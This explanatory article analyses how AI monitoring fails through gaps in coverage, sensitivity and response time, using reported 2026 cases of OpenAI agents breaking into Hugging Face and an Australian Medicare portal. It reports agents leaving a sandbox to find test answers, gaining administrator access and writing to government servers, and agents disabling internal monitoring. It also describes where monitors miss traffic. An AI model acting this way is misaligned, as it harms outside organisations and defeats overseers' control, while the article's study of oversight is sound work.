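Researchers measure a monitor's sensitivity on interactions they give it. In a real deployment, some activity never reaches the monitor, so the measured sensitivity doesn't apply to it. An alarm can also come after the harm, or come early but lead to no action. All three problems occurred at OpenAI in 2026, when its own agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal.

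| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Detection by OpenAI | 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | mid-August |
| Containment by OpenAI | first measures on 20 July, shutdown of the model family from 23 to 29 July | too late, as the access was two months old |
| Notice to the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September by the Australian government |

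### An evaluation without a monitor

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security weaknesses. The models worked as agents, without some of the safeguards in the customers' versions, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for the answers online and expected to find them on Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

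OpenAI's model reviewers had concentrated on the coding agents its staff used, not on research workloads like this one. The July evaluation ran without the reviewer from OpenAI's coding product. Preliminary experiments after the break-in suggested that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

OpenAI also says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company revised its monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect the next one. Alerts also help only if somebody acts on them, and staff had already received some.

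On 27 June a network security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using an internal software server as a message board, and advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the server, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the server offline and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. Another team had noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders handling the July alarm were unaware of it or its significance.

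Hugging Face found the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly detector that uses language models to sort through security data, and says that a correlation between several signals exposed the intrusion. The detector's task was fairly narrow because it examined one company's systems, where an intruder's commands are easier to distinguish from normal work. OpenAI's alarm on 19 July concerned a different attack, on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI staff linked the two attacks the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

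### A break-in found in old records

The Medicare case began with a harmless task. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia when it reached parts of a statistics portal that the government says were not public. A monitor that checked only the request would have found nothing to flag.

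OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation activity because of the Hugging Face incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency concerned, on 10 September. Staff read the email the next day, informed Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI had taken about two months to detect the access and nearly another month to email the agency. It says it wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

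The two sides still disagree about what the model did. OpenAI says it obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both say there is no evidence that it accessed patients' records.

### What a coverage figure counts

Coverage is the share of a model's activity that a monitor examines. In March 2026, OpenAI said its monitoring of internal coding agents did not cover less than 0.1% of their traffic, mostly in bespoke or local setups, IT Brief UK reported. This is the source of the 99.9% figure. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR later estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 on an internal programming interface was eligible for monitoring.

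The two figures are compatible because they are shares of different things. OpenAI counted coding agents, and METR's own figure for internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, was 99.2%. The lower range covers a wider set of agents but only the stronger models. The monitor also did not necessarily examine all "eligible" traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) explains that the estimate describes the system on and before 21 July and leaves out changes then in progress. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it has since patched every flaw they found that affected its production safeguards, but that the evaluators have not checked this.

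Even if OpenAI's 99.9% figure was exactly right in July, it would not have helped Hugging Face, because the figure covers agents doing coding work for staff, and the agents that broke in were not doing that work.

The share of traffic that a monitor receives can also be misleading if dangerous actions are unevenly spread. Suppose a monitor receives 99.9% of traffic, but dangerous actions are 1,000 times as common in the remaining 0.1%, perhaps because it comes from experimental setups with fewer safeguards. About half of all dangerous actions then occur in traffic the monitor doesn't receive. The share of dangerous actions that reach the monitor is a more useful figure, but an operator has to estimate it by sampling the unmonitored traffic.

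Monitoring coverage can fall while a system is running, and agents can cause the loss. According to *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026), OpenAI said in October 2026 that some of its agents had disabled parts of its internal monitoring. A monitor that has stopped receiving data raises no alarms, so the failure looks the same as a day without dangerous behaviour.

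An operator can check for missing traffic with very little memory. The servers that run the models hash each session's number and add up the hashes, keeping only the last 64 bits of the total. The monitor does the same for the sessions it receives. If it missed any, the chance that the two totals still match is about one in 18 quintillion. If it missed exactly one, the difference between the totals is that session's hash. This works only if agents can't alter either total. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues more generally that developers should protect the systems that record and display agents' behaviour as critical security infrastructure, and should treat transcripts as untrusted. The check also misses any model run on a server that isn't included in the count.

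### Multiplying coverage, sensitivity and time

Let c be the share of dangerous actions that reach the monitor, s the share of those that it flags, and a the share of flagged actions that somebody stops before the harm. The share of dangerous actions stopped in time is

c · s · a.

Each share refers only to actions that got through the stage before, so the multiplication is exact even if the stages are not independent.

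The last share, the fraction of cases in which the response comes in time, depends on how quickly harm follows. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Other harms take minutes. If the time from the first suspicious action to irreversible harm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of three hours, a response that takes d hours comes in time with probability e^(−d/3).

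Rein links to an OpenAI report of a case in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run didn't end until two and a half hours after that. This total delay of 2.8 hours gives a 39% chance of being in time. The table starts from this delay, 90% sensitivity and 85% coverage, a coverage figure near the middle of METR's range.

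| | Coverage | Sensitivity | In time | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 85% | 90% | 39% | 30% |
| Better detector | 85% | 99% | 39% | 33% |
| Wider coverage | 99% | 90% | 39% | 35% |
| Response within an hour | 85% | 90% | 72% | 55% |
| Response within 19 minutes | 85% | 90% | 90% | 69% |

The better detector cuts misses by 90% but raises the final figure by only three percentage points, while responding within an hour raises it by 25 points. Which change helps more could differ under other assumptions. In the Hugging Face evaluation, c was zero for the model reviewer, so improving s or a would have made no difference.

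OpenAI now aims to respond to severe alerts within roughly an hour. Its technical report sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The company expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when responders let the evaluation continue. The rule will also interrupt more legitimate research, since most alarms about rare behaviour are false. OpenAI has gone further for training runs, which the system stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞.

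With the starting figures, if an agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance of stopping at least one is 97%, but the chance of stopping all ten is almost zero. The chance of stopping all ten is what matters if any one attempt could be catastrophic.

### Text that the provider can't review

Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. Under a zero-retention agreement, a provider doesn't store a business customer's prompts and answers after the model has responded. Other services encrypt conversations so that the provider never has readable text, or run the model on the user's own device.

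Advocates of these services argue that people are better protected when a provider cannot read their conversations than when it only promises not to. Nobody can steal, leak or subpoena a conversation that the provider doesn't have. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, but the order did not cover business customers with zero-retention arrangements. Hospitals and law firms may have no right to let an outside company keep their clients' secrets. Private users tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and the advocates think they should be able to do so as freely as in a diary. Because real alarms are so rare, nearly everyone whose conversation a reviewer opens has done nothing wrong, which strengthens the argument.

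The safety argument against these services is that some dangers become apparent only later. Under zero retention a monitor can still block an answer, but the provider can't afterwards read a suspicious account's messages or reconstruct what an agent did. OpenAI found the Medicare access by reviewing records of old activity. If it had deleted those records in June, it would probably never have learned of the access unless the Australian government had noticed it.

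Encryption hides more of the traffic from monitoring. The most practical form today runs the model in a sealed area of a processor, like the one Google uses for its private usage statistics. A monitor inside that area can make the model refuse, but it can't pass the conversation to a reviewer without breaking the promise of privacy to the user. If the monitor releases only differentially private counts, one dangerous conversation can't set off a reliable alarm. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it can't decrypt, avoids the need to trust the processor but takes far more computation. If the model runs on a phone or laptop, the owner may be able to remove the monitor.

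As a compromise, the sealed monitor could send out an alert only when it is nearly certain of something catastrophic. Privacy advocates object that once such a channel exists, a government can demand that it report other things. Apple faced this objection in 2021 when it announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child abuse before uploading them, and it later dropped the plan. The objection is serious because users can verify which monitor is running but have little say over what a law might later require it to look for.

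How much a private service reduces safety depends on the harm. Fraud has victims who complain, and investigators can trace the money. A person who gets help with a biological weapon may leave no evidence outside the service until they use it. That is a reason to keep the most dangerous capabilities out of services that nobody can review, and to accept more privacy in services whose models can't do much damage.

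### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer receives no prompts, answers or account data from those copies, so it can't monitor how they are used. Users can also train the model further to weaken its refusals, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

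Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor its own servers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Governments could enforce this rule on commercial hosts, but they would struggle to enforce it on a person running a model at home or a criminal group with its own servers.

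Supporters of open weights make the strongest form of the privacy argument, because the text never leaves the user's building. They also argue that open weights help research, and much of the work on probes and rare failures described earlier used open models.

Monitoring a closed model prevents less harm if people can get the same help from an open one. If a fifth of dangerous actions moved to downloaded models, every percentage in the last column of the table would fall by a fifth. The benefit of monitoring therefore depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In August 2026, OpenAI expected many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face break-in (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

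Defences at the target still work, because they don't depend on whose model is attacking. Hugging Face's detector would have had the same chance of catching an attack by a downloaded model. These defences protect organisations that monitor their own systems well, but they don't help when someone reads a synthesis route on their own computer.

### What outsiders find out

The public learned of some incidents only because someone other than the developer revealed them. According to Nolan (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in 2026, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it.

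Legal duties cover such events unevenly. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Its definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it may well not cover an agent that reads files on a statistics portal. The reports go to officials and are exempt from public-records requests. The 15 days run from discovery, so a developer that doesn't monitor an environment, or keeps no records from it, discovers fewer incidents and has fewer to report.

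Beyond these duties, disclosure is voluntary. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI decides which cases meet its criteria.

Investigators have had trouble getting the underlying evidence. State attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI on 4 August to preserve its records of the Hugging Face intrusion. A month later, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested. Evaluators who are given access by a company can see far more, but they can publish only part of it. Rein and Kaufman's exercise produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a much shorter public summary. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of a monitor's weaknesses would help people and agents evade the monitor.

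The number of incidents a company discloses is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. OpenAI's count would rise if its agents misbehaved more often, but also if it monitored more of its research, searched more old records or reported less serious cases. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would also need to know how much activity the company had examined, what share it had not examined, and how long it took to discover each action.
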